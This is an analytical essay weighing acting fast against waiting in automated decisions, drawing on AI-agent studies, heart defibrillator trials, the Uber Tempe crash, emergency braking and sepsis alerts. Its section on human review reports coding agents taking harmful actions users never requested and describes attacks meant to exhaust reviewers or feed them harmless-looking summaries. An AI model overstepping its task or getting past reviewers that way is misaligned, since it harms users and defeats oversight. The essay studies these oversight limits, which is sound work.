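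Zheng and colleagues say they "theoretically show that this trade-off is not fundamental", meaning the trade-off between latency and the quality of decisions. Their argument compares a language model, the teacher T, with the program it writes, the student S. Let C be how well each would do if time didn't matter, and Λ how much each loses by being slow, so that actual performance is C − Λ. Then

teacher's advantage = (C_T − C_S) − (Λ_T − Λ_S)

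The program does better than the teacher if the teacher loses more performance by being slow than it gains from better judgement. This follows directly from defining Λ as the gap between ideal and actual performance, and it doesn't prove that a good enough program exists for any particular task. The trade-off also remains, because the program in this argument does better by giving up some capability for speed.

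The experiments are better evidence, but they don't test the argument. The 27 tasks pause until each action arrives, so slow decisions aren't penalized and the scores measure only C. The teacher was also barely tested, because Zheng and colleagues let a language model control a task directly in only one trial. In that trial, the model balanced a pole perfectly for 500 steps and took more than nine hours.

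The claim also does not cover novel decisions. Each program handles one task, and the language model knew that task's rules, inputs and goal while writing it. The final tests changed the random conditions but not the task. A bank could have a language model write a rule overnight against a familiar kind of theft, then apply it in a millisecond. But if a thief invents a new method, the bank has to work out a response while the money is being moved.

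This result is still useful for decisions that recur, because the bank can avoid much of the trade-off when it makes each decision by doing the reasoning in advance. Claude Opus 5 needed 23 hours to build its 27 programs, which is little time if they then make millions of decisions.

### Dividing the work among several agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team structure and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents work alone and the system joins their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, one agent hands out the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate. A hybrid team has a coordinator and some discussion among the other agents.

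The teams and the single agents had matching budgets for reasoning. The study therefore tests whether it helps to divide a given amount of reasoning among several agents, which is a different question from whether it helps to add more. These are the shares of tasks completed, some of them worked out from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report:

| Type of task | One agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
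|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Crafting objects in *Minecraft* | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Financial analysis can be split among agents. One can read the news about a merger, another the company's filings, and a third can assess the effect on its operations. Crafting is a short sequence in which a single agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and makes the object, with each step depending on the last. The multi-agent teams assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, then used much of their budget on messages.

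Averaged over all tasks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The best-supported pattern in the study is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Decentralised teams were an exception on office work, where they raised the score from 63% to 66%.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. When they compare how often teams and single agents fail at their tasks, the ratio is only about 1.1 to 1.3.

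A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), which cites the larger figures, helps to show why they can't be ratios of failure rates. If each of n agents errs independently with probability p, and any error spoils the result, the team fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ n · p

so it can fail at most n times as often as one agent. With p at 5%, three agents fail 14.3% of the time, or nearly three times as often. A ratio of 17.2 would take at least 18 agents, and the teams in the main experiments had no more than four.

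The bank could reasonably use a team when an investigation has separate parts, such as the login records, the payee's history and the customer's recent spending. It should be more reluctant to use one when each step depends on the result of the previous step.

### The same forty seconds with one agent or three

*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) found that a team of agents gave better advice than a single agent in about the same time. In the test scenario, a login service had begun to fail after an update, and the right response was to go back to the previous version. The single agent received one long prompt asking for a diagnosis, a plan and a risk assessment. The team was the same model called three times in a row, once for each job. The single agent took 41.6 seconds on average and scored 0.403 for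 quality, while the team took 40.3 seconds and scored 0.692.

The test is too narrow to show that systems in general can get better decisions, without extra latency, by organising the same work differently. All the trials used the same incident and the same very small model, with about 1 billion parameters. A program did the scoring, and no engineers had checked its scores against their own judgement.

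The scoring also favoured the team. Feasible advice earned up to 0.4, and both systems received the full amount. The remaining 0.6 was for specific details, such as version numbers, and for sharing words with a reference answer that named version 2.3.0. The team's instructions, as Drammeh prints them, include a request for version numbers and mention 2.3.0, while the single agent's include neither. The difference in quality may therefore come partly from the prompts.

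The team also received exactly the same quality score in all 116 trials, which is odd because the model's settings allowed its wording to vary. Drammeh interprets this as reliability, but it could also mean the scoring program missed real differences between the answers, so someone should check before a company relies on it.

### When longer reasoning spoils a right answer

Suppose an agent already has an answer that is right with probability p. If it keeps reasoning, it will correct a share c of its wrong answers and spoil a share s of its right ones. Further reasoning improves accuracy only if

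(1 − p) · c > p · s

Suppose extra reasoning corrects 30% of an agent's wrong answers but makes 5% of its right answers wrong. On hard cases, where the agent starts out 60% accurate, accuracy rises to 69%. On easy cases, where it starts at 95%, accuracy falls to about 92%. At these rates, extra reasoning helps only if the agent's initial accuracy is below about 86%, because a more accurate agent has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to lose. This may be one reason why extra agents stop helping when a single agent is already good.

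*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models often continued after reaching a correct solution and sometimes changed it to a wrong one. It distinguishes this harmful overthinking from wasteful overthinking, which adds delay but doesn't change the answer. The distinction matters to a bank because both kinds slow down each payment, but the harmful kind also makes the decision worse.

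*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that accuracy first rises and then falls as a model's reasoning gets longer. Some of that fall could occur even if length did no harm, because models tend to write more about hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. To find out whether length itself does harm, researchers have to vary it on the same questions. *Thinking Past the Answer* accepts that larger reasoning budgets often improve accuracy on average, but argues that the average hides cases where they don't.

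### What the extra time has to provide

Extra time improves accuracy when the agent can use it to get something it lacked, such as the customer's recent history, a model that can recognise the pattern, or answers to several separate questions at once. It can also help an agent work through a hard problem with the evidence it already has, as the planner did in AgileThinker. It is unlikely to help if the agent has no new evidence and was almost certainly right already. A better answer is no use if the account is empty by the time it arrives, unless the agent can monitor the account while it reasons and act early.

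The bank can measure much of this by running its agent on the same past cases with limits of 2, 20 and 200 seconds, and counting how many wrong decisions became right and how many right ones became wrong. It would then have to subtract the harm done during the wait, using records of how quickly money left the accounts. If raising the limit from 20 to 200 seconds corrected 30 decisions in a thousand but made 25 right ones wrong, the bank would be waiting three more minutes on every case for a net gain of five correct decisions per thousand.

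## Late action against premature action in medical devices, vehicles and aircraft

Engineers and doctors have set delays in automatic machines for decades. For a few of these machines, there is good evidence about what happened when they acted too soon or too late.

### Heart devices that wait

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a device under the skin that monitors a patient's heartbeat and treats dangerously fast rhythms with pacing (a burst of small electrical pulses) or a shock. The worst of these rhythms cause unconsciousness within seconds, so nobody can ask the patient for consent. Doctors decide in advance how fast the heart must beat, and for how long, before the device acts.

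For years they chose low thresholds and short delays. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that they believed only rapid treatment would prevent sudden death, so they accepted more inappropriate shocks. A shock is inappropriate if the rhythm wasn't dangerous. Such shocks are painful, and *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* reports that they can disturb the heart's rhythm and increase the risk of death.

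In 2012 Arthur Moss and colleagues published MADIT-RIT, a trial that tested whether the devices were acting too soon. It randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three ways of programming an ICD. The patients had an average age of 63, and all had received the device as a precaution, as the American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012) explains. These are the results after an average of 1.4 years:

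| Programming | When the device acts (beats per minute) | Patients with inappropriate therapy | Patients with appropriate therapy | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (514 patients) | 170–199: after 2.5 s; 200 or more: after 1 s | 20% | 22% | 34 (6.6%) |
| High-rate (500) | 200 or more: after 2.5 s | 4% | 9% | 16 (3.2%) |
| Delayed (486) | 170–199: after 60 s; 200–249: after 12 s; 250 or more: after 2.5 s | 5% | 6% | 21 (4.3%) |

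The high-rate and delayed settings, both slower to treat than the conventional one, each cut inappropriate therapy by about three quarters or more. Most of the therapy they prevented was pacing rather than shocks. Patients in the high-rate group also died at less than half the rate of those in the conventional group. The delayed group had a lower death rate than the conventional group too, but that difference could more easily be due to chance.

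The column for appropriate therapy helps explain why waiting worked. The share of patients treated for real abnormal rhythms fell from 22% to 6% under delayed programming, yet deaths didn't rise. The College's later summary, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), takes this to mean that many slower abnormal rhythms end on their own. It also suggests that pacing, which doctors had considered fairly harmless, may hurt some patients.

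The benefit of waiting can be written as a simple condition. Let q be the chance that the rhythm ends by itself during the wait, F the harm of an unnecessary treatment, and L the extra harm of treating late if the rhythm persists. Waiting is better when

q · F > (1 − q) · L

The fall from 22% to 6% suggests that q is roughly 0.7 for the rhythms that conventional programming treated, although these are percentages of patients, not episodes. At that value, waiting is better unless late treatment does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as unnecessary treatment. At 250 beats per minute, q is probably much lower and L much higher, which would justify the delayed group's wait of only 2.5 seconds at that rate.

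The finding about deaths is less certain than the one about inappropriate therapy. The College calls it hypothesis-generating, and Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues write in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* that its cause has not been fully evaluated. There were also few deaths, and Boston Scientific, which makes ICDs, paid for the trial.

A second randomised trial supports the finding on therapy. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that ADVANCE III compared devices that needed 18 fast beats out of 24 before acting with devices that needed 30 out of 40. At 200 beats per minute, the wait was at least 9 seconds instead of 5.4. The longer wait reduced inappropriate shocks, and patients fainted no more often. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose doctors went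 further and set the devices to treat only rates above 220 beats per minute. About 2% of patients a year had inappropriate therapy, and the investigators attributed no deaths to the programming, but the registry had no randomised comparison group.

*Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks in single versus dual chamber*, a later analysis of the OPTION trial, found that a higher detection threshold of 200 beats per minute reduced inappropriate shocks for devices that sense one chamber of the heart, but not for those that sense two. A second sensor might partly replace waiting because it gives the device better evidence immediately. But MADIT-RIT had no single-chamber devices and still found a large benefit, so waiting can still help devices with a second sensor.

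In an editorial quoted by Stuart in *AHA*, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff recommended "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy", although he accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms. Practice changed accordingly. *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients* reports that the recommendation in Japan after the trial was to delay therapy by 60 seconds, or only monitor, at heart rates from 170 beats per minute up to the zone for the fastest rhythms.

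*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* also proposes that patients confirm through a phone app that they need treatment. This would be a form of approval before action, but a patient who has fainted can't answer. The device would therefore have to act when it gets no answer, so patients would in effect have a veto, as at level six of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

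### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving software in control and an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs what the software registered:

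| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the path; plan to steer around it |
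| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the path; emergency, but braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds, gradual slowdown planned |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software's design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never classified her as a pedestrian. Quickest-detection methods are fast because they accumulate evidence, but this software discarded the record of her earlier positions each time it changed her classification. As a result, it repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object.

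When the software finally recognised an emergency, Uber's design called for one second of "action suppression", during which the software would verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator would take over. Uber told the investigators that it had feared false alarms could make the car carry out extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The fear had some basis, since Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. Needless hard braking makes such crashes more likely, although the count doesn't show how many followed sudden braking.

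Uber had also limited how hard the car could brake, to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), and how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. If the car could still avoid a collision within these limits after the suppression, it would brake as hard as they allowed. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the crash less severe. The NTSB concluded that this design increased the risks of testing on public roads.

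The speeds in the report allow a rough estimate of how much each restriction affected the outcome. To stop in time within Uber's braking limits, the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, a full second before the software detected the emergency. Removing only the suppression would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to the low or middle 30s, because the braking would have built up slowly. With the full braking that police thought possible on that road, about 0.92 g, the car needed around 21 metres to stop and had around 22. It might just have stopped if the brakes had acted instantly, but real brakes take time to act.

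Most of the delay came earlier, in the 4.4 seconds between when the software first detected the woman and when it recognised an emergency. If the car had begun to brake 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first classified her as a bicycle, it could have stopped within Uber's limits with several metres to spare. Early recognition mattered more because Uber had ruled out hard braking, but its software was poor at recognising hazards early.

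The suppression might have been more defensible if someone had been using that second to respond, but the car did not alert the operator when it began. She had been looking down at her phone, and the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing causes.

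The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but Uber's software turned this off whenever it took control of the car, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for which system to follow if both sent commands. The companies could have resolved conflicting commands by giving one system priority, as Simplex does. In Volvo's simulation, its system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of how she walked, partly because a slower car gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. These results may be optimistic, because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could handle pedestrians.

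After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available while its own software was driving. It also changed that software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even when a crash is unavoidable.

### Emergency braking in ordinary cars

Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which is on nearly all new American cars, applies the brakes if a driver doesn't react to an imminent collision. In a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Cicchino (2017) compared cars with and without such systems and found that a collision warning alone reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 27%, while a warning combined with AEB reduced them by 50%. If both kinds of car detected danger equally well, Inagaki and Sheridan's formula would imply that drivers responded to the warning in time in a little over half of the crashes that automatic braking would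 have prevented.

Cicchino found that automatic emergency braking designed to detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by about 27%, but found no benefit on dark roads without street lighting.

In 2024, the US road-safety agency NHTSA issued a stricter rule. New cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, brake for an imminent collision with another vehicle at up to 90 mph, and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA forecast that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

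Carmakers object to the 62 mph requirement in particular. At 31 mph, a car that brakes at 0.9 g needs about 11 metres to stop, so to avoid a stationary vehicle it must start braking at least 0.8 seconds before it would hit. At 62 mph it needs about 44 metres and must start 1.6 seconds before. The system therefore has to identify the obstacle reliably at four times the distance, and it intervenes when the driver still has twice as long to avoid the collision. A driver who swerves hard can move two metres sideways in about 0.9 seconds, so a car that brakes at 1.6 seconds may override a driver who was about to steer around the obstacle.

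The carmakers' trade group has sued to block the rule. According to a Reuters report carried in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, the group argues that the rule is practically impossible to meet with available technology and would make cars brake erratically. The group has an interest in predicting this, but some false activations have already happened. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks braked with nothing in the way, in some cases stopping completely in a traffic lane. Truckers have also blamed false braking on overpass shadows and on guardrails along curves. Complaints can't show how common the problem is, because many drivers never complain and the count doesn't include the miles driven without trouble.

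*NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (Jacob, 2026) notes that the rule includes tests intended to limit false activations. In one, a car drives over a steel plate like those that cover holes in the road. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. Both situations are well-known causes of false braking, but they can't represent everything a car meets in years of driving.

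On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers to meet its stricter automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard from September 2029 to September 2031. In its preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars didn't consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The 2029 deadline still stands, although FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* presents the change as already made. A safety group quoted by Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Manufacturers could still sell cars with existing AEB under the proposal, so a delay would postpone only the improvement from those systems to the stricter standard.

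### A fighter that pulls up at the last moment

The US Air Force began putting an automatic ground-collision avoidance system into its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When it calculates that a pull-up will soon be too late, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

Its developers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to prevent collisions. They put not impeding the pilot ahead of preventing collisions because fighter pilots dive at the ground and fly low through valleys on purpose. Pilots would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them, and would then lose its protection.

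The developers therefore defined a nuisance activation as one that came while a pilot would still have expected to recover comfortably without help. Test pilots flew at terrain and judged how late they were willing to pull up. The designers aimed to make the system act after that point but before recovery became impossible. The gap between these two points is small, so the system needs an accurate map and an accurate model of how the aircraft climbs.

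The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots. Each "save" is a judgement about what would have happened without the system, but some are hard to doubt. In a cockpit recording from 2016, a student pilot loses consciousness in a hard turn and the aircraft dives until the system pulls it up.

Waiting does almost no harm here until the last moment, because an aircraft that pulls out of a dive with a second to spare is as safe as one that pulled out earlier. Nearly every dive ends with the pilot pulling up, so the chance q is close to one for most of the descent. At the last moment, further delay could kill the pilot and destroy the aircraft, and that harm outweighs a nuisance even if q is still high.

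### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs and is often fatal. Harm from late treatment builds up gradually. In a study of about 49,000 patients in New York hospitals, Seymour and colleagues (2017) found that each additional hour before antibiotics was associated with about 4% higher odds of death. Many hospitals use software that scores patients for risk and alerts staff, who decide on treatment.

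An early alert is useful only if it is right often enough. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a model from Epic, a large supplier of medical-record software, on more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. In every 1,000 stays, about 66 patients had sepsis. At the study's threshold, the model flagged about 180 patients, but only 22 of them had sepsis. It therefore raised roughly seven false alarms for each true one and missed 44 cases.

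Some of the true alarms may also have come too late to help. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues tested how well the Epic model could tell which of two patients would develop sepsis. It chose correctly 62% of the time when they used only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. The figure fell to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected an infection, which can make alerts look accurate without giving doctors earlier warning.

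A system called TREWS had better results. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied it in five American hospitals, where it flagged 6,877 patients with sepsis before they had received antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had antibiotics ordered nearly two hours sooner after the alert than other patients, and their adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower. But the study didn't randomize response times, so clinicians may have responded faster to patients with obvious symptoms or when a ward was well staffed, and adjustments can't fully remove such differences.

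A randomised trial gives firmer evidence that alerts can help. Arabi and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, introduced alerts to 45 wards in Saudi Arabia in a random order, with about 60,000 patients. The rule was much simpler than TREWS and looked for at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. After adjustments, patients on wards with alerts were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. The trial shows that a crude rule can be worth having, but it is not evidence that a more complex model would do worse.

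A single false sepsis alert does little harm if a nurse can dismiss it after a quick look. If every alert from Epic's model had triggered treatment automatically, most of the patients it flagged would have received antibiotics they didn't need. A hospital can therefore accept many more false alarms from a system that alerts staff than from one that treats patients. There is still a limit, because staff who get seven false alarms for each true one may start to dismiss every alert.

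### Choosing how long to wait

None of these systems' delays would suit the others. A sixty-second delay can be right for a heart beating 180 times a minute but would be useless in a car. The F-16 and the car both delay acting for the operator's sake, but the car's designers can't copy the F-16, because the F-16's system already has the mountain's location, while the car's has to detect whether a pedestrian is there.

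Waiting can help because the danger may pass, as when a heart rhythm settles or a pilot pulls up, or because better evidence may arrive. Uber's one-second suppression of braking relied on both possibilities, since the operator might have taken over or the software might have found that the hazard wasn't real. Neither happened in Tempe, and the late response led to a death. Sepsis rarely resolves without treatment, so a hospital can justify waiting only by what staff learn in the meantime.

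The bank faces much the same situation when its agent suspects a thief, because a thief who has got into an account usually won't leave unless someone forces him out.

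## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Whether the bank should ask an analyst before acting depends heavily on d, the share of wrong actions that the analyst would catch. The examples so far have used either 90%, which is an assumption, or 13.6%, which comes from an experiment in which people reviewed an AI agent's commands. Other experiments point to higher rates, and comparing them helps show what a reviewer needs.

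Many organisations already rely on reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people review these requests. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

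The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, which reviews commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same.

The testers would also have added little to the check. It blocked 800 commands that they approved. If either could have blocked a command, they would have stopped 943 between them, or 89.6%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but commands that the software misses may well be harder for people to catch too. If the bank has an analyst double-check the payments its software has passed, the analyst's usual catch rate may not apply to them.

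The 13.6% figure warrants caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result while announcing that the automated check would become the default. The company doesn't report how often the testers or the check refused safe commands in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have caught 100%. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own files. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

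Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether one tester in seven is reliably careful or every tester is careful one time in seven. The bank could give the job to careful analysts in the first case, but would have to change the job in the second. The fall from 17% to 5% is also open to doubt, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with.

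Anthropic also looked at real use, in sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These users were working on their own projects, but they chose which mode to use, and an AI model graded the harm. Neither result is conclusive, but even if the true catch rate were three times what the experiment found, reviewers like these would miss most dangerous commands.

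### Commands and plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove they are careless, because if only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The comparison with plans is more revealing, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

A plan is usually in ordinary language, and users can compare it with what they want, which they know better than the agent does. A permission prompt interrupts them with a command whose effects may be hard to see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. In its collection of 290 incident reports, user review contributed to 105, including 80 in which actions were approved automatically and 31 in which the prompt was uninformative, with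 some overlap. Incident reports can't show how often prompts fail, but people who can't make sense of prompts have a reason to stop reading them. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

However, the 39% can't serve as an estimate of d, because people reject things for many reasons. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected code changes that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Only 35.7% of the rejections followed a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% were for workflow reasons, such as someone having already made the same change, and the rest had no visible reason.

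The bank could still have analysts review plans rather than individual commands. An analyst can give a considered answer about whether to freeze a family's account because of a new phone and a new payee, but probably can't about whether an agent should run a particular database command. The agent might not follow an approved plan, though, so the bank would also need software to check the individual steps.

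### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes as people gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. Over the same progression, users interrupt the agent more often. Those with around 10 sessions interrupt in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

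In Anthropic's interpretation, supervision changes form as users move from approving actions beforehand to monitoring them and intervening. It concludes that legally requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

A less comforting interpretation is that experienced users have largely stopped checking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that they let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. Many interruptions have little to do with errors. In 32% of cases, users interrupted to provide missing context or corrections, and in 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they correct or inform the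 agent in only about 3% of turns.

Some of the rise in interruptions may also be objections that users would otherwise have made by refusing a command. Once they have switched off approval, they have to interrupt instead. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Perhaps the agents got better. In an interview on Willison's weblog, Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, recalls reading every permission prompt "extremely carefully" at first and often refusing. She says she has been able to delegate more with each generation of models. Delegating more is reasonable under the asking rule, since a review is worth less when errors are rarer. But a user can run hundreds of sessions without encountering a disastrous command, so a good record on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how often disastrous commands will occur.

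These figures are inconclusive because none counts the harmful actions that users stopped. To measure d for supervision with intervention, researchers could plant harmful actions in sessions that run without approval and count how many of those actions users stop in time.

### What other experiments found

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, got a much higher catch rate from people without a software background. The 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and buying things. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved or refused each action blocked about 60% of these seven, while an automated reviewer blocked about 54% in another group. (These percentages follow from the counts and differences that Yan reports.)

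The 60% is more than four times Anthropic's 13.6%, probably because the task was easier. There were only 18 prompts, and comparing an everyday action with a request requires no technical knowledge. More than a third of the actions were also wrong, which constantly reminded participants that the agent could not be trusted. An analyst who sees one bad payment in a thousand gets few such reminders.

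A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked. Yan's study compares whole designs, so it doesn't show why this happened. People who had written their own rules may have felt protected by them.

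This result complicates a popular remedy, which is to ask people less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends its reviewer 500 actions a day may be less safe than one that sends five, because a tired reviewer will approve a malicious action buried among harmless ones. Suppose the system selects cases that contain a share r of all the wrong actions. Reviewing only these catches more errors than reviewing everything if

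r · d(few) > d(many)

where d(few) and d(many) are the reviewer's catch rates with few and many cases. With Anthropic's 17% and 5%, a selection that contains more than about 29% of the wrong actions does better than a full review. But Yan's third group shows that a shorter list doesn't guarantee a higher catch rate.

Checking more carefully doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily noticed mistakes that caused visible failures, but when faulty code passed the automatic checks, they often missed the fault while feeling highly confident. Many had tested the code, but with generic tests that couldn't reveal the problem, and some saw evidence of the fault but misread it.

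A check is useful only if its result would differ when the agent is wrong. An analyst who rereads the agent's summary of a payment will find it just as convincing the second time, but one who phones the customer on a number the bank has held for years may learn that the customer never made the payment.

Better displays may not be enough to help reviewers catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors in a long display of the agent's steps. When a new display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The bank therefore can't judge a new display by asking analysts whether they like it.

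Most of these experiments also don't include an attacker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind's work anticipates attacks meant to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. A thief who knows that the bank's analysts get careless after 50 cases could first make 50 unusual but legitimate payments.

### How automation weakens the people who supervise it

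*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described a similar problem in control rooms. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

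The operator's skills also fade with disuse, but taking over requires more skill than usual because something has probably gone wrong. It also requires an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge mentions operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An analyst called in by an alert has no such preparation, and neither does a developer returning to an agent that has worked alone for an hour. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with the automated check than it did under the previous default.

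Bainbridge's deepest objection is that checking decisions the person couldn't have made is "an impossible task". If the bank uses an agent because analysts can't weigh hundreds of clues at once, an analyst can't confirm that the agent weighed them correctly. The analyst can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

Human reviewers often defer to the machine, which is called automation bias. The column in The Straits Times mentions drivers who followed their navigation systems into rivers, and an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road.

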